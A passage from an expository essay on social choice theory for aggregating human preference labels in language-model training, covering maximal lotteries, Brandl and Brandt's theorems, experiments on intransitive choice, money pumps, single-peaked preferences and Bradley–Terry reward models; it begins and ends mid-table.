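| Expected utility with u = (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
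| Expected utility with u = (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under expected utility, the advantage of A over C is the sum of the advantages of A over B and B over C. Under pairwise comparison, it is no bigger than either of them. Other SSB utilities make it larger than the sum, as in regret theory, where people give extra weight to large missed gains. The three conditions include neither transitivity nor the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Adding both axioms gives expected utility again.

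### The Steinhaus–Trybula paradox

Pairwise-comparison preferences can form a cycle even when the ranking of responses is consistent. Suppose an annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, D, in that order, where D is the garbled string from the earlier example. Brandl and Brandt consider three lotteries.

| Lottery | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
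| r | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

- p against q: C beats D and loses to A, so p returns the better response with probability 0.6 and q with probability 0.4.
- q against r: q wins whenever it returns A, with probability 0.4. r wins when it returns B and q returns D, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Otherwise both return D.
- r against p: B beats C and D loses to it, so r wins with probability 0.6 and p with probability 0.4.

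The annotator therefore prefers p to q, q to r and r to p. Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described this kind of cycle in 1959. It requires at least four ranked responses, and it cannot happen under expected utility, which gives each lottery a single score.

Such a cycle can be reasonable. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most over a year. A broker who wants the reward should pick whichever portfolio is likelier to beat its rival, and for some portfolios these choices form a cycle. The cycle makes it hard to choose when p, q and r are the only options. But if the annotator can also choose mixtures of them, continuity and convexity guarantee a best option in every closed convex set of lotteries, a result that Brandl and Brandt take from Hugo Sonnenschein. Here the best option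 is to choose p with probability 1/11 and q and r with probability 5/11 each. The annotator finds this mixture as good as each of the three, so has no reason to exchange it for any of them.

### What people choose in experiments

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design lotteries that might produce cycles in real choices. They asked 100 students to choose between pairs of lotteries from 11 sets of three, and asked every question twice. The students received the prize from one randomly drawn question. In one set, X paid £15 with probability two-thirds and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability one-third and £5 otherwise. Someone with pairwise-comparison preferences would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

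On average, 26.5% of the students' answers to a set formed a cycle, with 59% for the set just described and 6% for a more standard control set. Random answers would produce an average of 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, so the repeated questions are better evidence than the average. Excluding the control, students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, compared with about 125 if they had answered randomly, and 117 of the 366 were cycles.

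This experiment is better evidence against expected utility than for pairwise-comparison preferences, though Brandl and Brandt cite it as significant evidence for the latter. Pairwise comparison allows cycles in only one direction, and most of the cycles ran the other way, by 19 percentage points to 7. In the set above, most students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. An SSB utility can represent cycles in either direction.

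Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated answers to separate mistakes from real preferences. The evidence for cycles became weaker but did not disappear. About 11% of the estimated preferences fitted pairwise comparison, and about 18% were cycles in the opposite direction. Violations of transitivity were statistically significant in four of the 11 sets. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original findings, but took no position on the direction of the cycles.

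A later replication, Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), found fewer cycles. It used four of the sets that had produced the most cycles, and 24 students each answered every question 60 times over 30 sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random. Of the other 22, seven had significantly intransitive preferences at least part of the time, three in the direction of pairwise comparison and four in the opposite direction. Only one student's choices fitted pairwise comparison throughout. In the set with £15, £10 and £27 (dollars in the replication), the estimated share of cycles against pairwise comparison fell from 51% in the original data to 2%.

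None of the three extensions described these students well. Pairwise comparison accounted for about 9% of the estimated preferences, and expected utility with a standard curve for the value of money accounted for 29%. Thirteen students mostly chose whichever gamble had the narrower range of prizes. Even stochastic dominance failed for some students. Each session included two choices in which one option dominated the other, such as $8 for certain against an equal chance of $8, $9 or $10. Five of the 22 students chose the dominated option more than half the time.

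Both experiments used small sums of money, which people can compare easily. Two answers to a grieving person can't be measured in a common unit like money, so we should be cautious about applying these percentages to annotators. But given these results, developers have little reason to assume that any single extension describes everyone.

### What labels on single responses leave out

If annotators have pairwise-comparison preferences, their rankings of the responses to a prompt determine all their preferences over lotteries for that prompt. Under expected utility, strength of preference also matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons between responses can always find the model a developer would most prefer. In their example, a model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt but has slightly worse style than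 its rival on two others, so counting wins favours the rival.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. If an annotator would pay $9 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A, B has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. This assumes that utility rises in proportion to money. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, though nobody had to pay. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. Some advantage was likely, since only the first model had seen such amounts in training, but the result does suggest that the amounts carry information that ordinary comparisons lack.

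A preference for variety is harder to capture. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of asking a model for a random digit. People don't mind whether it returns 3 or 5, but they would object if it nearly always returned 7. Under both expected utility and pairwise comparison, an annotator who is indifferent between all the digits must also be indifferent between all lotteries over them.

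No SSB utility can represent a taste for variety. Suppose an annotator prefers an even mix of A and B to either response alone. Convexity then makes every mixture of A and B worse than the even mix, including the even mix itself, which is impossible. Becker and colleagues use a weaker version of convexity that restricts only the sets of better lotteries, so an annotator can prefer one mix of responses to everything else.

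A user who asks once may not care how varied the other responses would have been, but a developer or a user who asks repeatedly may care a great deal. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a case with one poor response and two good ones, one of which is very slightly better than the other. Someone might want the model to return the two good responses about equally often, but maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the slightly better one.

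Annotators may also want a model never to give a particular response, D. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but would choose B for certain over any lottery with a tiny chance of D. This violates continuity, which requires that a lottery between A and D be better than B when the chance of D is small enough. Expected utility can approximate such a preference by giving D a very low utility, but a label that only ranks D last does not show how low that utility should be.

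### Comparing sets of samples

Annotators can judge a lottery indirectly, by looking at several samples from it. Wang and colleagues extended DPO and a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), to compare groups of responses. For random number generation, they marked evenly spread groups as preferred and uneven ones as rejected, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 pairs of groups. The group version gave a more even spread than the ordinary version on 95% of test prompts for IPO and 80% for DPO. The group versions also gave a more even mix of genres in fiction and more varied images of people in different occupations.

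These results show that training on groups can make a model's output more varied, but they do not show what people want, because the researchers decided which groups to prefer. The method also scores a group by averaging the scores of its members, so it has no separate term for variety. It can still reduce an excess of 7s, because 7 appears more often in the rejected groups, so training lowers its score. When GPT-4o labelled groups of answers to general instructions, comparing groups worked no better than comparing single responses. Comparing groups did help when the researchers assumed that a stronger model's answers were better, which suggests that the benefit in that test came from averaging out wrong labels.

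Other methods use sets of responses without asking anyone to compare the sets. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) put the chosen responses in one pool and the rejected ones in another. They sort each pool by a score computed from the model's probabilities, and train the model so that the chosen pool scores higher at every rank. This is stochastic dominance between two sets of scores, but the labels still apply to individual responses. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts sets of accepted and rejected responses, and proves under simplifying assumptions that larger sets reduce bias in attributes such as length.

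People judged sets of images directly in *It's Never Too Late* (2026), a study of image generators. Participants saw two grids of four images and chose the one with more variety. The researchers collected ten judgements per comparison on 80 prompts, and their method for increasing variety had the highest win rate on all three models. Participants could evidently do the task, but they did not say which grid they preferred.

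Small sets of samples will also usually miss rare responses. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a set of four samples will include one only about 4% of the time. An annotator would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

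## The possibility theorem for continuous and convex preferences

Arrow required the group preference to be transitive. Economists usually defend this requirement on the grounds that a group has to choose something, and in a majority cycle, a majority would prefer another response to whichever one developers pick. Brandl and Brandt show that this defence fails when the group can choose a lottery, and that Arrow's other conditions then lead to one particular rule instead of a dictator.

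### A best lottery without transitivity

With finitely many options, a preference has a best option in every subset only if it has no cycles. Many economists therefore replaced transitivity with weaker conditions that still exclude cycles. The resulting rules have no dictator in Arrow's sense, but most give some people a weaker kind of dictatorial power or have other serious faults.

Mixing any two lotteries gives another lottery, so a preference over lotteries can be convex. Sonnenschein's result applies to a group's preference as it does to one annotator's, so if the group's preference is continuous and convex, every closed convex set of lotteries contains a best one, even if the preference has cycles.

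A group's choices from different sets must also be consistent with one another. Brandl and Brandt use two conditions for this, both adapted from Amartya Sen.

- Contraction: if the group chooses a lottery from some set, it also chooses that lottery from any smaller set that still contains it.
- Expansion: if the group chooses a lottery from each of two sets, it also chooses that lottery when both sets and all mixtures between them are available.

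They prove that a choice rule meets both conditions exactly when it always picks the best lotteries under some continuous and convex preference. This result doesn't require transitivity either. Arrow suggested in 1951 that the paradox might disappear under a broader idea of rationality that took lotteries into account.

### Theorem 1: the preferences annotators may have

Brandl and Brandt assume that the group and every annotator have SSB preferences, which include both expected utility and pairwise comparison. They ask which of these preferences annotators can hold if the rule is to satisfy anonymity, Pareto optimality and IIA. They use Schmeidler and Kalai's weaker form of IIA, which applies only to the full set of lotteries over a given set of responses.

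The answer requires a rich domain, meaning that the collection of preferences an annotator is allowed to have meets four conditions.

- It treats responses alike. If an annotator may hold some preference, they may also hold the one that results from relabelling the responses.
- Annotators may be indifferent between everything.
- If a preference is allowed, so is its exact reverse.
- Take any allowed preference and up to four responses. Some allowed preference ranks those responses in the same way and puts a further response below them.

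Theorem 1 shows that with at least four responses and a rich domain, an anonymous rule can satisfy Pareto optimality and IIA only if every allowed preference follows pairwise comparison.

The second and fourth conditions are easy to accept for language models, since annotators often have no view and there is always a worse text. The first is more doubtful, because if everybody prefers fluent text to garbled text, the real domain does not treat responses alike. The rule that the theorems single out still works on this narrower domain, but other rules may too.

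The proof begins by showing that an annotator's ranking must determine all their preferences between lotteries. Suppose it does not, and that the domain includes expected-utility preferences with utilities (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) for A, B and C. One annotator has the first preference. Another has the reverse of the second, with utilities (0, 0.1, 1), and everyone else is indifferent between all lotteries.

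These two annotators disagree about every pair of responses. An argument like the one in Arrow's proof shows that if the group sided with the first annotator on one pair, it would do so on every pair. Exchanging the two annotators' preferences would then reverse the group's preference, which anonymity forbids. So the group must be indifferent between A, B and C, and hence between all lotteries over them. But both annotators prefer a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C to getting B for certain. The first values the lottery at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the second values the lottery at 0.4 and B at 0.1. By Pareto optimality the group must prefer the lottery too, which contradicts its indifference.

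Each ranking therefore allows only one set of preferences over lotteries, and the rest of the proof works out what it is. If someone ranks three responses A, B, C, swapping the labels A and C reverses the ranking, so it must also reverse all their preferences over lotteries. This can happen only if B is as good as an even chance of A or C, which means that φ(A, B) = φ(B, C). If a fourth response D ranks below C, the same argument gives φ(A, C) = φ(C, D) for A, C and D, and φ(B, C) = φ(C, D) for B, C and D. All these values are therefore equal, as pairwise comparison requires.

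The argument needs a fourth response, D, so it doesn't work with only three. A preference for A over C may then count for slightly more than a preference for A over B. Brandl and Brandt show that if the other two values are 1, φ(A, C) can lie anywhere between 1 and 1 + 1/n for n annotators, or between 1 and 1.01 for 100 annotators.

Anonymity is also essential. Brandl and Brandt describe a rule that weights three annotators 2, 3 and 4. It has no dictator and meets the other conditions on a rich domain that includes some preferences outside pairwise comparison.

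### Theorem 2: how the group combines them

Theorem 2 covers rich domains of pairwise-comparison preferences with at least five responses. It says that a rule satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA only if the group's SSB utility is a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities,

φ(p, q) = w₁φ₁(p, q) + … + wₙφₙ(p, q),

where every weight is positive and stays the same for all profiles. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which leaves a single rule. Brandl and Brandt call it pairwise utilitarianism. Between two responses, the group's φ(a, b) is simply the majority margin of a over b.

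Withdrawing a response can change an annotator's scale under relative utilitarianism, but not under pairwise comparison, where φ is always 1, 0 or −1 for two responses.

In the proof, Brandl and Brandt add a response that everyone ranks last and use it as a common unit for measuring the group's preferences. This lets them show that the group's φ(a, b) depends only on who prefers a, who prefers b and who is indifferent. They then use a profile with five responses to show that a coalition's weight is the sum of its members' weights.

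| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First coalition | X, A, B, C, Y |
| Second coalition | B, Y, C, X, A |
| Everyone else | C, X, A, Y, B |

One lottery gives X or Y with equal probability, and another gives A, B or C with equal probability. Drawing one output from each gives six equally likely pairings, and in each of the three rankings X and Y together win three of them. Every annotator is therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the group must be too. Writing out the group's φ for these six pairings gives an equation that holds only if the combined weight of the two coalitions equals the sum of their separate weights.

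The weights must be positive because of Pareto optimality. If some annotators had zero or negative weight, the group would not prefer a to b in a profile where only those annotators preferred a and everyone else was indifferent.

The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, but IIA links different profiles, so the weights must be the same in every profile. The result needs at least five responses, because with four, Brandl and Brandt construct a rule that departs from the weighted sum in a single profile where Pareto optimality imposes no constraint.

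### The best lottery in the running example

The theorems do not apply directly to the running example because it has only three responses, but we can add two garbled strings that all 100 annotators rank last. These strings do not affect the group's preferences between lotteries over A, B and C, by IIA, and the best lottery gives them zero probability.

Under pairwise utilitarianism, the group compares two lotteries by their expected majority margin:

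φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)q(b)m(a, b), summed over all responses a and b,

where m(a, b) is the margin of a over b. Equivalently, draw one response from each lottery and pick an annotator at random. The group prefers p if the annotator is more likely to prefer the response from p. A lottery that no other lottery beats in this sense is a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984.

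A lottery is maximal if it does not lose to any single response, because its margin against another lottery is an average of its margins against the individual responses. This gives three conditions, one for each response.

| Opponent | Expected margin of the lottery | With A 0.5, B 0.2, C 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20p(C) − 30p(B) | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| B | 30p(A) − 50p(C) | 15 − 15 = 0 |
| C | 50p(B) − 20p(A) | 10 − 10 = 0 |

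None of these margins may be negative, so p(C) must be at least 1.5 times p(B), p(A) at least 5/3 times p(C), and p(B) at least 0.4 times p(A). The product of these three factors is 1, so all three conditions must hold with equality. The only maximal lottery therefore returns A with probability 0.5, B with 0.2 and C with 0.3.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B comes first under the Borda count and wins the largest pairwise majority, yet it gets the lowest probability. Oddly, a larger majority for A over B would raise the probability of C.

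This lottery ties with each of the three responses and therefore with every other lottery over them. Brandl and Brandt call this unusual for a unique best outcome, and it happens only when the best lottery gives every response some probability. The lottery has a margin of 100 against either of the garbled strings.

Annotators can be unevenly divided even when the expected margin is tied. If they have pairwise-comparison preferences, 60 of the 100 prefer C for certain to the maximal lottery. The 25 who rank C first have a φ of 0.7 in favour of C. The 35 who rank C second have a φ of 0.3 in favour of C, because the lottery returns A, their last choice, more often than B, their first. The other 40 rank C last and have a φ of 0.7 in favour of the lottery, so the totals are 28 each way.

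Majority voting between lotteries is an alternative that also satisfies anonymity, Pareto optimality and IIA, but it may leave no lottery unbeaten, as Richard Zeckhauser found in 1969.

Maximal lotteries, by contrast, always exist. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) describe them in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* as the optimal strategies of a game. Two players each name a response, and the first receives the majority margin of their response over the other's. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an optimal random strategy, and linear programming finds it efficiently once the margins are known. The solution is unique whenever the number of annotators is odd. With an even number, ties can occur. For example, if there are only two responses and the annotators split 50 to 50, every lottery over them is maximal.

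If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it, so how often the rule randomises depends on how common cycles are. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and a standard model of political preferences, in which a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options but only 59% with 50. The maximal lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, even when there were 30. Language models have far more possible responses, so these figures may not apply to them.

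One of the other versions of the rule uses only the direction of each majority and ignores its size, so in any three-way cycle it gives each response a probability of one third. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that the versions based on the size of majorities are the only Pareto-efficient ones, although they are among the easiest to manipulate.

### Withdrawing a response

Suppose developers withdraw C. The group now chooses among lotteries over A and B. A beats B by 65 to 35, so the best lottery always returns A. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 1 and the probability of B falls from 0.2 to 0, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

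This does not violate IIA, because IIA restricts how the group compares lotteries, not the probabilities in the lottery it chooses. The group still prefers A to B by a margin of 30, as it did when C was available. Among lotteries over A and B alone, it always preferred the one with the higher probability of A. Choosing A for certain was a poor choice when C was available because C beats A.

The maximal lottery also satisfies contraction, which applies only if the lottery the group chose is still available. A lottery that returned C 30% of the time is no longer available once C is withdrawn, so contraction doesn't apply. Withdrawing one of the garbled strings leaves the chosen lottery available, and it remains the best one. The Borda count does violate contraction, since it switched from B to A when C was withdrawn, although B was still available.

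A stronger condition could require the ratio of A to B to stay at 5 to 2 after C is withdrawn. The resulting lottery would return B two times in seven and lose to A by an expected margin of about 8.6. Brandl and colleagues mention that Prasanta Pattanaik and Bezalel Peleg proved an impossibility theorem in 1986 using a stronger form of contraction for lotteries. Avoiding Arrow's impossibility result therefore depends on accepting the weaker form. That form is reasonable for a group that evaluates whole lotteries, but it may not satisfy a user who liked getting B occasionally.

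### What the theorems give up

The group preference is not transitive, even when the annotators agree. If all 100 annotators ranked four responses the same way, each of them would have the cyclic preferences over lotteries that Steinhaus and Trybula described. By Pareto optimality, the group would then have the same cycle.

Like pairwise comparison, the rule also ignores how strongly annotators feel. Only the group's preferences have strengths, which are the majority margins. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their rule is no more utilitarian than the Borda count, which also adds up scores based on rankings.

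A more serious problem is that annotators may not have pairwise-comparison preferences. The experiments by Butler, Pogrebna and Birnbaum suggest that few people do, at least for gambles with money. If they don't, Theorem 1 becomes an impossibility theorem. The main exception is when annotators only divide responses into acceptable and unacceptable, because expected utility then agrees with pairwise comparison, and the rule amounts to approval voting. In other cases, developers who used the rule could choose badly. In the example with two expected-utility annotators from the proof of Theorem 1, all the margins are zero, so the rule might return B with probability 1 even though both annotators prefer the same lottery to B.

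IIA holds only for sets built from whole responses. It can fail for other pairs, such as B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The lottery is preferred by 65 annotators: the 40 with the ranking A, B, C and the 25 who rank B last. But the group prefers B, with an expected margin of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 30 = 2. If the 40 now move B to last place, no annotator's preference between B and the lottery changes, but the group now prefers the lottery by a margin of 30.

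No rule would satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2 if IIA had to hold for every convex set of lotteries. The narrower version of IIA seems to be enough for developers who add and remove responses. It would fall short if they had to choose between two finished models and wanted the choice to depend only on annotators' preferences between those two.

Finally, the group cannot be treated as one more annotator. Suppose one annotator prefers A to both B and C and is indifferent between B and C, while another prefers both A and B to C and is indifferent between A and B. With equal weights, the group's φ is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Pairwise comparison would require all three values to be equal, which no positive weights can achieve because the third is always the sum of the first two. If the group's preferences had to be of the same kind as the annotators', the impossibility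 would return. Developers who combine annotators within each country before combining the countries must therefore pass on each country's margins, because passing on only its majority preferences could change the result.

### Whether a cyclic group preference is irrational

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades in which someone with such preferences pays to end up with what they already had. The simplest version fails against anyone who looks ahead. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes one that works even against someone who does. In the running example, it starts with a group that has A and knows which offers are coming.

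1. The group may pay a small fee to keep A, which ends the trading.
2. If it declines, it may exchange A for B, which also ends the trading.
3. If it declines again, it may exchange A for C.

At the last step, the group would take C, which it prefers to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the group would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and paying a small fee for A, so the group pays. It could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers.

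Brandl and Brandt give two replies. One comes from Fishburn, who complained that the argument uses money, over which preferences are transitive, to judge preferences that are not. This is not very convincing. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a detailed defence of expected utility theory, points out that the fee could be any small loss the group cares about.

Their other reply is stronger. The pump offers A, B and C but no mixtures of them. A group that could choose any lottery would pick the best one and would not trade it for any later offer. This also answers a related worry in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that someone with cyclic preferences cannot choose the best option because each option is worse than some other.

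In the running example, the maximal lottery ties with everything, so the reply also requires the group to refuse trades that it does not strictly prefer. If the group accepted trades when indifferent, it could exchange the lottery for C, pay to move from C to B, pay again to move from B to A, and then exchange A for the original lottery, losing both payments.

How much the objection matters depends on how developers use the group preference. If they choose once from all possible lotteries, as the theory assumes, the cycle does no harm. But if they compare the current model with one new candidate at a time and keep whichever the group prefers, they could replace a model that always returns A with one that always returns C, then B, then A again. A majority would support each change, and the developers would pay for training every time.

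One can also reject the conclusion that exploitable preferences are irrational. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both that cyclic preferences lead to exploitation and that exploitation implies irrationality. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, argue that cyclic choices can be justified even for one person. Brandl and Brandt suggest that readers who dislike cyclic preferences could regard the rule as combining people's choices into a group choice, which would still satisfy contraction and expansion. Requiring transitivity would make Arrow's theorem apply again.

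### Another argument for the same rule

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig also derived maximal lotteries, but without assuming anything about how annotators compare lotteries. They start with rules that turn rankings of responses into lotteries and require these rules to satisfy two consistency conditions.

Population consistency requires that if two separate groups of annotators would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together also choose it. Composition consistency concerns variants, which are responses that every annotator ranks next to each other. Adding a variant must not affect the probabilities of responses that are not variants, and the variants must share their probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

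Suppose that the model can also return B′, a rewording of B, and that 60 annotators prefer B to B′ while 40 prefer B′. The maximal lottery still gives A 0.5 and C 0.3, and B keeps its 0.2 because a majority prefers it to B′. This condition is particularly useful for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Without it, developers might change how often the model offers religious comfort or practical steps just by sampling more versions of secular sympathy.

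Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both conditions if it only selects winning responses without setting their probabilities. If a rule may return lotteries, the only one that satisfies both is maximal lotteries. Their theorem also assumes that the rule is continuous and almost always returns a single lottery.

The proof first shows that the two conditions imply majority rule when there are only two responses. If the rule sometimes returned a lottery that is not maximal, one could then construct profiles with a Condorcet winner for which the rule must return two lotteries, one that selects the winner with certainty and one that gives several responses equal chances. This would happen throughout a region of profiles, so it would not be true that the rule almost always returns a single lottery.

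Returning the favourite output of a randomly drawn annotator satisfies population consistency, and adding B′ would not change the probabilities of A and C. But this rule would split the remaining probability between B and B′ using only the annotators who rank one of them first, whereas composition consistency requires the split to depend on every annotator's preference between the two.

In a way, the theorem also settles an old dispute. Population consistency is the main property behind the Borda count, while the Marquis de Condorcet wanted rules to choose a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Maximal lotteries satisfy both requirements, but rules that only select winners cannot. Brandl and Brandt (2026) report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, for such rules, the conflict already appears with three options and at most nine voters.

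The 2015 theorem described profiles by the fraction of voters with each ranking. The 2026 paper extends it to finite numbers of individual voters and weakens the continuity condition, but the theorem still requires infinitely many possible responses. If the number of possible responses is finite but at least four, other rules also meet the conditions, though their lotteries are still approximately maximal. A language model with a limit on response length can produce only finitely many responses, so the theorem does not strictly single out maximal lotteries in that case. The theorems on convex preferences do apply to finite sets of responses, but they require annotators to have pairwise-comparison preferences.

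## Restricting the rankings annotators may hold

The theorems on convex preferences restrict only how annotators compare lotteries, not how they rank responses. Economists had earlier tried to avoid Arrow's theorem by restricting the rankings themselves. The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on profiles with a majority cycle, like the running example. If annotators' rankings never produce such a cycle, majority rule gives the group a transitive preference, and developers can choose the best response without a lottery.

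### Single-peaked rankings

Suppose the possible responses to a medical question differ only in how cautious they are. S is a direct answer, M adds a short warning, and R is a refusal that recommends seeing a doctor. Each annotator has a favourite level of caution and, of two responses on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Economists call such rankings single-peaked, and Duncan Black studied them in 1948. An annotator who likes S best must rank the responses S, M, R, and one who likes R best must rank them R, M, S. An annotator who likes M best can put either of the others second. This leaves four of the six possible rankings and excludes the two that put M last. With ten responses on a line, only 512 of about 3.6 million rankings are single-peaked.

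Majority preferences cannot form a cycle here. If a majority prefers S to M, everyone in that majority ranks the responses S, M, R, because nobody ranks M last. So they also prefer S to R, and S beats R. By the same reasoning, if R beats M, then R beats S. A cycle would require S to beat M but lose to R, or R to beat M but lose to S, and neither is possible.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking sets of three is enough to rule out cycles. Majority rule therefore always returns an ordering when the number of annotators is odd and their rankings are single-peaked, and it already met Arrow's other conditions. If we line the annotators up by their favourite level of caution, the middle annotator's favourite response wins.

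The rankings in the running example cannot be single-peaked, because whichever response we put in the middle of the line, some annotators rank it last (35 for A, 25 for B and 40 for C). With B in the middle, the groups of 40 and 35 do have single-peaked rankings, so the cycle occurs even though 75% of the annotators fit the same line.

### More than one dimension

Responses usually differ in several ways. Suppose annotators care about length as well as caution, and each prefers the response closest to their own ideal combination. Three responses can then form the corners of a triangle, with length on one axis and caution on the other. For each pair of responses, the line of points equally far from both separates the annotators who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The three lines meet at a point and divide the plane into six regions, one for each possible ranking. Annotators could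 therefore hold all three rankings in the running example, so a cycle is possible again.

Le Breton and Weymark's 2011 overview, which Brandl and Brandt quote, names only one case in which the usual economic restrictions on preferences satisfactorily avoid Arrow's impossibility. In that case, options lie along one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Lotteries rarely meet this condition, because lotteries over just three responses form a two-dimensional triangle.

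One dimension may be enough when annotators judge something narrow, such as how strongly to word a warning. It is less likely to be enough for general annotation, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues found disagreements about length, complexity and how to interpret an unclear prompt. Developers could ask about one dimension at a time, but they would then have to combine the dimensions, and they would face the same problem with criteria in place of people.

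### Acceptable and unacceptable responses

If annotators only divide responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which economists call dichotomous preferences, the group can avoid Arrow's theorem however many ways responses differ. An annotator who accepts both or neither of two responses has no preference between them, so the majority margin of one over the other is the difference between their numbers of approvals. Majority preference therefore ranks responses by their number of approvals and cannot cycle.

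An expected-utility annotator with dichotomous preferences wants the highest chance of an acceptable response. The group can therefore rank lotteries by the expected number of annotators who accept the response, which is approval voting. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the group must also have expected-utility preferences and there are at least four responses, this is the only anonymous rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA on a sufficiently varied set of dichotomous preferences.

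They also prove that no wider range of expected-utility preferences would work, as long as it treats responses alike, allows complete indifference and includes the reverse of every preference. If annotators could rank three responses strictly, one might rank them A, B, C and another C, A, B, while everyone else is indifferent. These two disagree about A and C, and about B and C. As in the proof of Theorem 1, an anonymous rule that satisfies the other conditions must be indifferent when two annotators oppose each other, so the group is indifferent between A and C and between B and C. By transitivity, it is also indifferent between A and B. But both annotators prefer A to B, so the rule violates Pareto optimality.

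This proof requires the group preference to be transitive. Without that requirement, Brandl and Brandt find a rule for two annotators and three responses that allows evenly spaced utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The theorem also doesn't cover single-peaked rankings, because they treat responses in the middle of the line differently from those at the ends.

In the running example, approval voting could select any of the three responses, depending on which ones annotators consider acceptable.

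| Who accepts what | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts only their first choice | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Everyone accepts their first two choices | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| Only the group of 35 accepts its second choice | 40 | 35 | 60 |

These annotators have strict rankings, so asking only which responses they approve of would discard part of those rankings. Approval voting is better suited to questions with two answers, such as whether a response breaks a rule. Preference labels often record which of two acceptable responses is better, and dichotomous preferences cannot represent that difference.

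### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Reward models usually restrict preferences in yet another way. Developers fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response y beats response y′ to

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

The model rules out cycles, because a response wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when it has the higher score. It also requires the strengths of preferences to add up, because the log odds of a win, log(P/(1 − P)), equal r(y) − r(y′). If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the actual share is 60%, no scores fit exactly, even though there is no cycle. In the running example, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.62, 1.10 and 0.41, which add up to 2.12. Under the model they would add up to zero, because the score differences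 cancel.

This assumption can fail for a group even if it holds for each member. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) consider annotators who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. Their average choice probabilities may not fit any such model and can contain a cycle. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to these averages still produces scores. If annotators compare every pair equally often, those scores rank the responses as the Borda count would. The scores alone do not show whether the averages contained a cycle.

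### Annotators as directions in feature space

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score from them, so it cannot score each response independently of the others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. Each annotator ranks responses using their own weights, and the group's ranking must also come from some set of weights. Ge and colleagues call this linear social choice.

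This restricts annotators very little unless there is only one feature, in which case only two opposite rankings are possible and majority rule works. With two features and three responses that do not lie on one line, each of the six rankings comes from some set of weights. The running example is therefore possible, and Arrow's theorem applies to those three responses.

When each response's score can be set independently, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks one response above another whenever every annotator prefers the first. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail when the reward model must compute scores from the responses' features, both for Bradley–Terry and for a broad class of other convex loss functions.

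Their construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth. Sixty per cent of annotators value both equally, so their weights are (1, 1). The other 40% dislike detail and do not care about warmth, so their weights are (−1, 0). The numbers below follow a simulation by Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
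|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| X′ | 1.99 | 1 | 2.99 | −1.99 |
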